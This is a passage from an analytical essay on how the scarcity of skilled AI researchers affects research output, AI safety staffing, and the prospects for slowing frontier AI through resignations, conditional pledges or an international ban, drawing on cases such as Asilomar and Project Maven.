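| Epoch AI researchers, cited by Forethought | 0.7 | American manufacturing |
| Forethought | 0.83 to 1 | Judgment |

Forethought also doubts that researchers need frontier-sized experiments. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments of that size. If such experiments had been essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it apparently didn't. This is a good objection, but the work of Gundlach and colleagues weakens it. If much of the measured progress came from using the transformer at ever larger scale, progress could look steady even while researchers were finding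 fewer new ideas.

*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the separate problem that the production function describes a single period, but ideas accumulate. A better algorithm found this year lets the same chips run more experiments next year, so a shortage of compute may ease over time even if nobody buys more. Likewise, a company that loses researchers this year also loses the discoveries that would have made next year's research easier.

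Better data would help more than another argument about the formula. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) suggest randomly assigning researchers compute budgets of different sizes and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive. As a cheaper test, they propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from doubling either one alone but a lot from doubling both, that would suggest a low value of s.

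### What companies spend on each

Companies now spend much more on compute than on people. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that compute cost Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined. Its share of spending was 70 percent at Anthropic, 57 percent at MiniMax and 61 percent at Zhipu, according to Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, which uses Epoch AI's data. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and about a sixth as much, $1.7 billion, on staff, according to Kabir's article on Anthropic's prospectus.

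These totals cover more than research. Anthropic's compute bill includes the cost of answering its customers' requests, and its staff bill includes salespeople's pay. For research alone, Ho and Whitfill guess that 59 to 75 percent of the money goes to compute and the other 25 to 41 percent to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar estimate from 2024 that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models.

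Under certain conditions, such shares show how much each input contributes. A company that spends well moves money between chips and people until an extra dollar spent on either brings the same progress. If people take up a third of the research budget, hiring 1 percent more of them costs a third of a percent of that budget and should therefore raise research output by about a third of a percent.

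But this shows only the effect of small changes. In the worked example, 1 percent more labour adds about half a percent to output whether s is 0.5 or 1, so a company would divide its budget the same way. If it lost nine tenths of its people, however, its remaining output would depend heavily on s. We can't work out which value applies from a single year of a company's accounts.

The reasoning also assumes that a company can hire as many people as it wants at the going rate. If it can't find another lead at any price, it will spend little on leads, even though one more might be worth far more than the salary. A small wage bill can therefore be a sign of scarcity. By contrast, spending money to keep people away from rivals makes their contribution to research look larger than it is.

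With those reservations, we can use the shares to get a rough answer. We assume that people account for a third of research spending, so a = 2/3, and that compute stays fixed.

| Skilled labour | Research output if s = 0.5 | Research output if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Double | 1.20 | 1.26 |

Doubling the supply of equally skilled people would raise research output by 20 to 26 percent. The figure may be lower today because compute spending has grown so fast. If people's share of spending has fallen to 15 percent, doubling them would add only about 11 percent with s = 1. The figure could also be higher if the main shortage is of leads and companies can't hire more of them.

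Research is only one source of progress, since a company can also train a larger model with methods it already has. Labour in the formula also includes AI systems that do research, so the shortage of people may have less effect on a company that uses these systems heavily. A company that lost nine tenths of its skilled people and couldn't replace them with AI would need roughly two to four years to do a year's research.

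## Does the scarcity shape what kind of AI gets built?

Skilled people seem to have little influence over frontier companies' main products, which closely resemble one another even though different people built them. Their choices matter more in areas that no company urgently needs, such as unfashionable methods, long scientific projects and much of the work on AI safety. Some of these areas have so few people that losing a handful can do real damage.

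### From universities to companies

Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic together employ more than 80 professors, by The Atlantic's rough count. Two Chinese technology sites describe the count differently. IT168 says the companies hired these professors from American universities over the past few years, in subjects including mathematics, physics, philosophy and economics. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (爱范儿, 2026) calls them "current or former" professors, which could include people who left a university long ago or who still teach.

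Those eighty people are a small part of a larger move from universities to industry. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers by linking publication records to US Census employment data. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. About 70 percent of those who left universities stayed in industry for the next five years.

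Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry with similar researchers who moved from one university to another. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 65 percent fewer papers a year and receiving 530 percent more patents, relative to the others. The rise in patents is smaller than it sounds, because the chance of getting any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points. The moves took place between 2004 and 2018. Companies have become more secretive since then, so the loss of published research may now be larger.

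The quality of the research may also change. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki et al., 2021) found that researchers' citation impact rose at first after they joined a company, then declined the longer they stayed. A later study by Jurowetzki's group, cited by Akcigit and colleagues, found that people who move to industry produce less novel work. But some of the best industry research never appears in a journal, so papers and citations are a poor measure of what a company researcher achieves.

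Open models may suffer most when academics leave for AI companies. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张 relays The Information's interviews with two Berkeley computer scientists. Jennifer Chayes, a dean, thinks the departures weaken the West's ability to compete with China in open models. Joey Gonzalez would like academics to spend time in industry and bring what they learn back to their students, but he expects most of those now on leave to stay at the companies. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, who recently joined Meta, had supervised a doctoral student who built Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model.

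AI companies are also hiring people who might otherwise study them from outside. Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three leading economists who work on AI's effect on jobs, according to a Washington Post article by Tiku that Jewish World Review reposted. The economists may do excellent research there, but their employers have an interest in the results. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

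### A narrower range of methods

If most able researchers work for companies that want similar products, other approaches to AI may get little attention. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger et al., 2020) looked for signs of this in the text of AI preprints and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research but more influential, and concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and compute. Companies did less research on other methods, on AI's social and ethical implications, and on uses in fields such as health.

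A more recent measurement suggests that the narrowing has continued. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares papers by their Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how much two texts differ in how often they use each word. It is zero when the frequencies match and largest when the texts have no words in common. Computer science papers have grown more alike as researchers concentrate on deep learning and generative AI, while physics and mathematics papers have hardly changed since 2022. Some of the similarity comes from the papers' format rather than their subject, so the study also measured the distance with 105 stock phrases removed.

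The AAAI panel was worried enough about this to give the diversity of research approaches its own chapter. Elsewhere in its report, AAAI says that formal reasoning, in which a program follows strict logical rules and can guarantee its conclusions, is "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI. Yet 61.8 percent of those who answered a survey question about human-level reasoning thought that at least half the techniques needed to reach it would have to be symbolic, a family of methods that includes formal reasoning. That estimate looks less convincing now because language models have become much better at reasoning since the survey, though many systems that do mathematics still use a formal program to check their proofs.

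None of this shows that a shortage of people caused the narrowing. Researchers may have gathered around deep learning because it works. In 2020 Sara Hooker, then at Google, offered another explanation, the "hardware lottery", in which a method can win because it suits the chips that happen to be available. Jurowetzki and colleagues also found that deep learning specialists were especially likely to leave for industry, which should leave universities with relatively more people who work on something else.

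Universities may not make better use of the people they lose, either. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) compares academic, industry and mixed teams, and no type of team comes first in both novelty and impact. Still, a field that concentrates on a few methods risks neglecting an important one. Research on neural networks survived years of neglect because people like Hinton and LeCun could keep working on them at universities. If the next important method is equally unfashionable today, it may also depend on a few people, and a company can now offer each of them several times their salary to work on language models.

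### How many people work on safety?

AI safety research is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous abilities. Capabilities research is work to make models able to do more.

The latest public tally of the field, from 2025, estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. The figures for 2022 were about 300 and 100. The compiler estimated each organisation's staff from clues such as published research plans. The tally leaves out many people who work on safety at places that don't call themselves safety organisations, especially universities. The compiler has also revised old figures upwards, raising the estimate of technical researchers in 2016 from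 fewer than 50 to more than 100.

Published papers suggest a larger field. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had language models classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, or from about 35 papers to about 1,290. If each of the 2025 papers had four authors, and each author worked on two of them, about 2,600 people wrote them:

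1,290 × 4 / 2 = 2,580

Most of these people probably work on safety only part of the time. The growth also depends on how safety research is defined. Silva and Oduro counted work on "highly capable systems" as safety but put explanations of narrower models in another category, so similar research could start to count as safety just because the models improved.

Safety staff are a small minority at the companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that four companies had about 373 safety staff in total, or 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. The numbers ranged from two or three at xAI to about 200 at OpenAI.

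That percentage makes the imbalance in research look worse than it is, because most employees don't do capabilities research either. If 15 percent of the 11,000 work on training models, as the earlier estimate assumed, that is about 1,650 people, or between four and five for each person in safety. But 11,000 looks low, since LinkedIn showed more people than that at OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone in 2025. With the earlier estimate of 2,750 people working on training, the ratio is about seven to one.

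Published output is also a poor measure of effort. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* compares the share of safety work in what the companies publish, but warns that the companies have different standards for what they blog about or include in an index of papers. A company could also publish its safety research and keep its capabilities research secret, which would make its safety share look much too high.

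Because so few people work in the field, their interests help decide which dangers get attention. Silva and Oduro found that 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers, and that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. They trace this to the intellectual roots of the safety movement. Part of the gap comes from their method, which gave each paper only one main subject and placed discrimination under ethics. But companies' safety policies show a similar pattern. Most set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and few set any for discrimination.

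### Is safety short of people?

Leaders in the field think the scarcity does shape what kind of AI gets built. At a meeting in February 2026 on threats to humanity's survival, attendees broadly agreed in their memos that talent, rather than funding, was the tightest limit on AI safety. Many of them run organisations and struggle to fill jobs, so they know the problem well but may overrate it. Some thought the greatest need was for experienced people who could start and lead organisations, not for more junior researchers. When the organisers asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, only 15 percent of attendees picked technical safety research.

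Safety teams compete with capabilities teams for the same people because the work is similar. To test whether a model will deceive its users, a researcher has to train models, design tasks, write scoring rules and work out whether an odd result is a real behaviour or a bug. Someone who can do that is also well suited to making a model better at coding. A company can therefore move people into or out of safety work quickly.

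Safety teams also need compute, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes safety research as competing for it with capabilities research and paying customers. In 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Fortune reported the following year that the team doing this work never received that much, and Jan Leike complained when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled for compute. According to 爱范儿, the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind because she needed its data, compute and budget for frontier safety research. The shortage of compute at universities thus influenced where she worked.

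Other safety problems persist because companies have no reason to apply known fixes, and more researchers or chips would do little to solve them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among researchers from many countries, a lack of scientific progress may not be the main obstacle to managing AI's risks. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to prevent them, but market incentives alone didn't lead companies to do so.

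The shortage of people therefore probably matters most for small independent organisations and for problems nobody yet knows how to solve. Inside the companies, it may matter less than the decisions of managers who control compute and release dates.

### Do safety researchers speed up capabilities?

Critics of safety work at frontier companies often point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that helped OpenAI create ChatGPT, the product that set off the race. People compare a model's outputs, and training strengthens the kind they prefer. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included several safety researchers used the technique to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 human judgments. The aim was to let people convey goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained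 this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, defended it in 2023. He argued that leaving the technique unused would at best have hidden models' abilities for a while, and that progress would have been more sudden once developers caught up. This is plausible, since companies had strong reasons to make their models follow instructions. But a delay can be useful if people spend it preparing, and the defence depends on the assumption that they wouldn't have used the time well.

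Interpretability research has had similar side effects on a smaller scale. Anthropic's researchers studied how transformers learn to continue a pattern they have already seen, and researchers at Stanford then used a test based on that work to design an alternative to the transformer.

Another objection is that Anthropic's commitment to safety, which Fortune credits with attracting some top engineers, also helps it hire people who work on capabilities. Critics point out that people worried about AI helped found or fund all three of the best-known frontier companies. Some also compare AI with other industries, where engineers normally make a machine safe by first deciding what it is for and who will use it. A safety team can't do that for a general-purpose system, so in their view the team mainly makes the system look acceptable.

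Defenders reply that somebody less careful would otherwise take the job. They also argue that some problems appear only in the most capable models, which outsiders can't study properly.

A rough calculation helps to show where the risk lies. Suppose a tenth of the work of Olson's 373 people helps capabilities as much as ordinary capabilities research would. That is like adding 37 people to the 2,750 who work on training, an increase of 1.4 percent. If people account for about a third of research output at the margin, as in the previous section, output rises by less than half a percent:

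0.1 × 373 / 2,750 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0045

By these numbers, the everyday work of safety researchers hardly speeds up capabilities. But one of them could occasionally discover something as useful as learning from human feedback, and an average is a poor guide to the risk of such rare events. The average also leaves out the effect of a safety reputation on recruitment.

The dispute depends mostly on whether good safety methods could arrive in time without access to frontier models. If they could, a worried researcher should work elsewhere. If they couldn't, some acceleration may be worth accepting, though a researcher can still choose projects unlikely to advance capabilities. An outside regulator would struggle to enforce that choice because, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* points out, safety and capabilities research are hard to tell apart, and genuine safety work can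 advance capabilities.

### When a few people leave

Anthropic's founding is the best-known case of a small group changing the industry. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper. They and several colleagues left and started Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety.

Their departure did little to change what OpenAI built. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, so it had evidently found or trained others who could lead such work. Anthropic built a similar product. By its own account, it had an early version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. A few cautious people could delay their own company's product, but they couldn't stop OpenAI from starting a race with ChatGPT a few months later.

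The founders had more influence over how Anthropic trained its models. In December 2022 the company published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic also invested early in interpretability and published a safety policy in 2023, before its main rivals did. The founders probably made these things happen sooner, though others might have done them eventually.

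Competition has since limited what the founders can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's registration filing as showing that the founders can largely run Anthropic indefinitely. But in his reading, Anthropic also says there that it won't slow down alone, and that it will lose to its rivals unless AI helps it build better AI. If even founders with that much control feel they must keep pace, less powerful employees can't have much say over the main direction. But a filing is written to reassure investors, so it may understate what the founders would give up for safety.

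Noam Shazeer's career supports the same conclusion. He left Google in 2021 because it wouldn't release a chatbot he had helped build, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), and then co-founded Character.AI to make chatbots. It was ChatGPT's popularity, rather than his departure, that persuaded Google to release its own chatbot in 2023. Google only later brought Shazeer back to help lead Gemini.

Rival groups also tend to reach similar ideas at about the same time. OpenAI released its first GPT in June 2018, and Google released BERT, another transformer trained on a huge amount of text, that October. But GPT predicted the next word, while BERT filled in missing ones. The few people behind GPT may therefore have made models that can hold a conversation arrive sooner, even if somebody else would have built one within a few years.

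Markets and compute explain less about projects with no obvious customer. DeepMind kept a team on AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, for years, and the work won John Jumper and Demis Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to a Financial Times report relayed by 爱范儿, Google DeepMind reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the year to July 2026, and nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors left Google. Jumper worked on a team trying to improve AI coding before he joined Anthropic in June. Pushmeet Kohli, Google's head of AI for science, says the science teams have broadened their work rather than changed direction.

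Google DeepMind seems to have changed its priorities before the departures. Jumper hasn't explained his move publicly, but Fortune (2026) reports a sense that science matters less there now than it did just before ChatGPT. Departures can still make such a change harder to reverse, because research programmes depend on trust and shared knowledge that teams build over years, as Axios notes. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that institutions and teams matter more than individual stars.

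Resignations in protest have had even less visible effect. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, warned that "the world is in peril", but the companies kept releasing new products.

Jumper's arrival at Anthropic may be a better test of individual influence. Amodei has said that the company intends to do more in biology, so it had probably chosen that direction before it hired Jumper. If Anthropic builds something that rivals with similar compute can't match for several years, Jumper and his colleagues will deserve much of the credit. If Google and OpenAI have equivalents within months, the industry was probably going to build it anyway.

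## Could skilled people slow AI by refusing to build it?

Skilled people could delay advanced AI by refusing to work on it, but they probably couldn't stop it without help from governments. One person's refusal hardly changes the pace. If half the field refused, research might slow by a fifth to a quarter. To stop it completely, well over nine in ten of the people able to do the work would have to refuse. Nobody has yet organised a refusal close to that scale.

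### One person leaves

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September 2026, after three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or call for different conditions. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. But Hubinger was still at Anthropic, and the companies kept developing AI. The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

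The effect of a departure like Coxon's depends on replaceability, meaning how much of the person's work someone else would do instead. If the replacement does the job 90 percent as well, the company loses only a tenth of one person's work.

That figure is often too low. The career advice charity 80,000 Hours apologised in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) for sometimes oversimplifying the idea. It pointed out that an employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and that the next best candidate may be much worse. Delays also matter, because a company that leaves the job empty for six months and then hires someone 90 percent as good loses 55 percent of the first year's work.

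The replacement also has to come from somewhere. Suppose a researcher leaves the industry and her company hires someone 90 percent as good from a rival. The rival then fills its own vacancy with an academic who is 80 percent as good as she was. Her company has lost a tenth of her work, but the industry has lost a fifth:

(1 + 0.9) − (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.2

If a researcher leaves one AI company for a rival, the industry loses little or nothing. OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers have tended to make this move, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026).

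Leaving can also make a company less careful. One reader who commented on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a forum post that begged staff to quit, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50 percent but still advised worried researchers to stay. The reader argued that the researchers' replacements would probably be almost as good at the work and care far less about the danger, and that those who stayed could help press for a pause when enough colleagues were ready. This advice makes sense for someone who would speak up later. But the same argument for waiting applies every year, so someone who keeps accepting it will never act.

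A resignation can still have some effect. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left the company in October 2026 over its military contracts. She also published her employment contract, which banned staff for life from disparaging the company. DeepMind is now considering changing that clause, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). This may make it easier for others to speak out, but it doesn't slow the training of any model.

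### Many people leave together

Good replacements run out when many people leave at once. Imagine a company with 100 equally productive researchers. Outside the company, 20 people could do the job 90 percent as well, another 30 could do it 60 percent as well, and no one else could do it at all.

| Researchers who leave | Share of the company's work lost | Average loss per leaver, as a share of one person's work |
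|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 20 | 2% | 10% |
| 50 | 14% | 28% |
| 80 | 44% | 55% |

If researchers at rival companies leave at the same time, all the companies have to share those 50 outsiders, so the losses grow sooner. Compute also makes the losses rise more steeply as more people leave, because the first departures matter less if the remaining researchers can make good use of the chips. By the earlier production function estimates, a company would lose 21 to 25 percent of its research if half its skilled people left, and 54 to 75 percent if nine tenths left.

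Stopping the work altogether is much harder. Suppose that *N* people in the world are able to build a frontier model and that one project needs *m* of them. Refusal stops every project only when fewer than *m* people remain willing, so the share who refuse must be greater than:

1 − *m*/*N*

If 2,000 people are able to do the work and a project needs 150, more than 92.5 percent (1 − 150/2,000) must refuse before the project runs short of people. If it also needs 10 of the world's 200 leads, more than 95 percent of the leads must refuse before it runs short of them. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real ones. With 5,000 able people, the first threshold would be 97 percent, and with a project that needed 300 of the 2,000, it would be 85 percent.

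A project needs both groups, so a shortage of either would stop it. Creating a shortage would take at least 1,851 refusals among the 2,000 but only 191 among the leads, so a campaign might do better to concentrate on leads. But leads have the most money and status to lose, and each one who refuses creates an opening for an ambitious deputy. If 100 deputies turned out to be good enough to lead, there would be 300 leads, and at least 291 would have to refuse.

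The formula also makes refusal look easier than it is. It treats the number of skilled people as fixed, but companies would train more, and plenty of people seem to have the ability but not the experience. Companies would also offer more money to anyone still willing, which would tempt some refusers back.

On the other hand, the people who remain willing may work at different companies. If 500 were left, spread evenly over ten companies, none would have the 150 people it needed until some changed jobs. That could take months, especially if they lived in different countries.

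Current support is far below these thresholds. Even "Pacing the Frontier", which asked only for the means to slow down later, attracted at most a tenth of any company's staff. Some researchers would probably never join a refusal, and in the first example above, 150 of them would be enough to keep one project going. Daniel Eth's *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?* lists reasons why people who fear extinction keep working on AI, including the beliefs that AI will reduce other catastrophic risks by more than it adds and that AGI would be worth building even if it caused human extinction.

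### Delay instead of prevention

If the aim is only to delay AI, no minimum number of people has to refuse, because each refusal helps a little. If half of all skilled people refused and nobody replaced them, a year's research would take about 15 or 16 months. Short or partial walkouts would do much less. By the same formula, a six-month walkout by 30 percent of researchers would cause a delay of about three weeks.

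The delay also depends on who refuses. If only the leading company's staff refuse, the next company soon takes the lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Refusals are likely to be uneven across companies, because people worried about AI tend to gather at particular ones.

Even a short delay can be useful. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the systems they build next won't destroy humanity. Three extra months could matter a lot if researchers had just found a serious fault in a model and needed to understand it, but much less if everybody spent the time preparing a larger training run.

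### Pledges that depend on other people

A researcher who quits alone gives up a salary and changes very little. A conditional pledge is meant to solve this problem, because signers promise to act only if enough others sign too. Many crowdfunding sites work the same way, taking backers' money only if a project reaches its target.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, proposes that researchers pledge to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier company sign. The post leaves both numbers open. Researchers could keep the pledge by taking leave, walking out, or coming to work and doing only safety research. The idea came partly from an agreement among biologists to stop work towards mirror life, organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things.

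The first step would be a survey asking whether staff would accept any version of the pledge. If enough would, a website would collect signatures under real names, check where each signer worked, and keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. Until then, it would publish a running total for each company without identifying the company. The post names seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

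The proposal has serious practical problems, and its author admits most of them. The website would have to verify where people work without alerting their employers, and the author knows of no risk-free way to do that. People who walked out might lose their jobs, and those in the United States on work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China could face scrutiny from the government as well as their employers.

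Requiring enough signatures at every company also lets the least willing staff block everyone else. Suppose each of the seven companies has a 70 percent chance of reaching its target, independently of the others. The chance that all seven do is about 8 percent:

0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08

The true chance would be higher if success at one company encouraged people at the others. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise it to about 17 percent, but some American researchers might then refuse to sign because they feared China would catch up.

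One reader doubted that a walkout would achieve much, because progress may depend more on compute and data than on researchers. The reader also wanted the pledge to require work on safety. They estimated that less trustworthy companies were only two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would also need people from xAI. The author replied that companies were generally thought to still need their researchers, but that a walkout might not be able to have a major effect for much longer. The author also noted that the list already included xAI and Meta.

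Even a perfectly secure website would help only researchers who would gladly stop if everyone else did. Those who would rather keep going while rivals stop have no good reason to sign, because a walkout elsewhere is a chance to get ahead. "Pacing the Frontier" suggests that quite a lot of people are in the first group, but they gave up little by signing it, so the proposed survey would be worth doing just to check this.

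The author thinks even failure would be useful, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and that the industry can't regulate itself. But people might refuse to sign because they distrust the website or fear for their visas, in which case governments would learn little about whether researchers want a pause.

Companies could make a similar agreement among themselves. *Coordinated Pausing* describes one scheme in which they agree in advance to pause under certain conditions, and another in which they all pause if any company's model fails an auditor's tests. A company pause has a big advantage over a walkout because it also stops the employees who want to continue.

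### Refusal required by law

A law against building advanced AI does more than individual refusal. A company can replace a researcher who quits, but if the work is illegal everywhere, the replacement can't do it openly either. An effective international ban would also weaken the argument that someone worse will build it otherwise, since the ban would bind rivals too.

The most detailed proposal is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations and required approval for those above 10^22. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many. The draft would also ban research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. Work on AI for a particular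 use, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal.

Limits on training alone would not last. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. A model that needs 10^24 operations today would then need fewer than 10^22 after a little over four years:

ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2

After that, a developer could train the same model without asking anyone. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the idea of restricting research but see no other way to keep the limits on training effective.

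A ban is more practical because so few people can do the work. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors to six leading models, got 2,708, and rounded up to about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. They also quote David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI lab and in 2025 thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model.

If each team of inspectors did one interview a day for 200 working days a year, fifty teams could interview 5,000 people twice a year. Covering ten million people with basic technical knowledge of AI would take 100,000 teams. Governments would also rely on auditors in companies, ordinary intelligence work, and insiders who report violations. A small population of skilled people also has a drawback for inspectors, because a secret project wouldn't need many people either.

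Scher speculatively guesses that a ban would cut research effort to 1 to 10 percent of its former level, assuming that most people and companies would obey the law, investors would leave, and the work would become shameful. The figure also depends on how credible enforcement is. If effort is roughly proportional to the number of people, 20 to 200 of the 2,000 in the earlier example would carry on. A project in that example needs 150 people, so on this estimate a ban could stop every project or leave enough people for one. The outcome would also depend heavily on whether those people were scattered around the world or together in one government's secret laboratory.

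The draft would restrict liberty considerably. Governments would have to stop people from publishing, teaching or funding banned research, and inspectors could monitor where researchers worked. The United States already treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether that rule violates free speech. Machine learning is a much wider subject than bomb design and has many more harmless uses.

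Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse for freedom. They write that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power. This is a good answer for people who expect someone to build such a system soon, but others would be giving up real freedoms to avoid a danger they consider remote. In his later paper, Scher warns that governments could use some enforcement methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

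Enforcement might also fail. The United States used arms-export rules to restrict encryption until 1996, but the encryption program PGP still spread around the world after its release in 1991. Many AI experiments fit on a single server, which inspectors would struggle to find. Training a large model is much harder to hide, so the ban would probably be more effective at stopping large models than at stopping the research behind them.

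If all else failed, the draft would allow members to sabotage or attack facilities where people were trying to build superintelligence. This threat might deter a small country. But attacking a country with nuclear weapons could start a war far worse than most of the harms AI has caused so far, so other governments might not believe the threat.

The ban would also delay benefits. Specialised systems could continue to improve, but general-purpose models, which increasingly help scientists, would not. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and say that the halt might have to last for decades. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the halt. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand, or who doubted that a halt would reduce the risk, could reasonably conclude that the lost medicines and wealth mattered more.

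According to Scher and colleagues, no government currently has the political will for such an agreement. If that changes, monitoring a few thousand people will be enough only while people still do most of the research.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to let most of the work resume with safety precautions but kept a ban on the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

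This is the best evidence that scientists can agree to stop, and Scher and colleagues cite it for that reason. An equivalent for AI would be an agreement among researchers not to build certain kinds of system until they were confident the systems were safe. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes this option.

But Berg's group asked for much less than people who want to stop frontier AI do. Biologists put off a few kinds of experiment for about seven months and had plenty of other work to do. Most depended on public grants, so the US government could later make safety rules a condition of funding. They could also reduce the danger by using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent. Many of them worry about AI systems gaining greater general ability, which is also what their employers sell.

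### Google and Project Maven

In 2018, a small share of Google's employees persuaded the company to change its mind about a military contract. About 4,000 of them, roughly one in twenty of the parent company's 85,000 or so employees, signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Several resigned. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's managers at first defended the contract, then decided not to renew it.

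The protest changed what Google did, but it didn't stop the project. According to The Next Web, the data company Palantir took over the work and has since invested $13 billion in Maven. Google's contract had been worth only a few million dollars, so a company of its size could easily give it up to keep thousands of employees happy. Frontier AI would be much harder to give up because it is a central part of Google's business.

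Protest has since become less effective at Google. In April 2026, more than 600 employees sent the chief executive an open letter objecting to military use of the company's AI. The same day, Google signed a contract that gave the Pentagon access to its models for classified work, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. That February, however, Google had left a narrower project, a Pentagon drone-swarm programme. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

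Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain voted 98 percent in favour of forming a union in response to the April contract, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. By December, a formal election covering 1,200 employees in London was approaching. Steinhorn reports that the organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, while DeepMind says a union can negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay.

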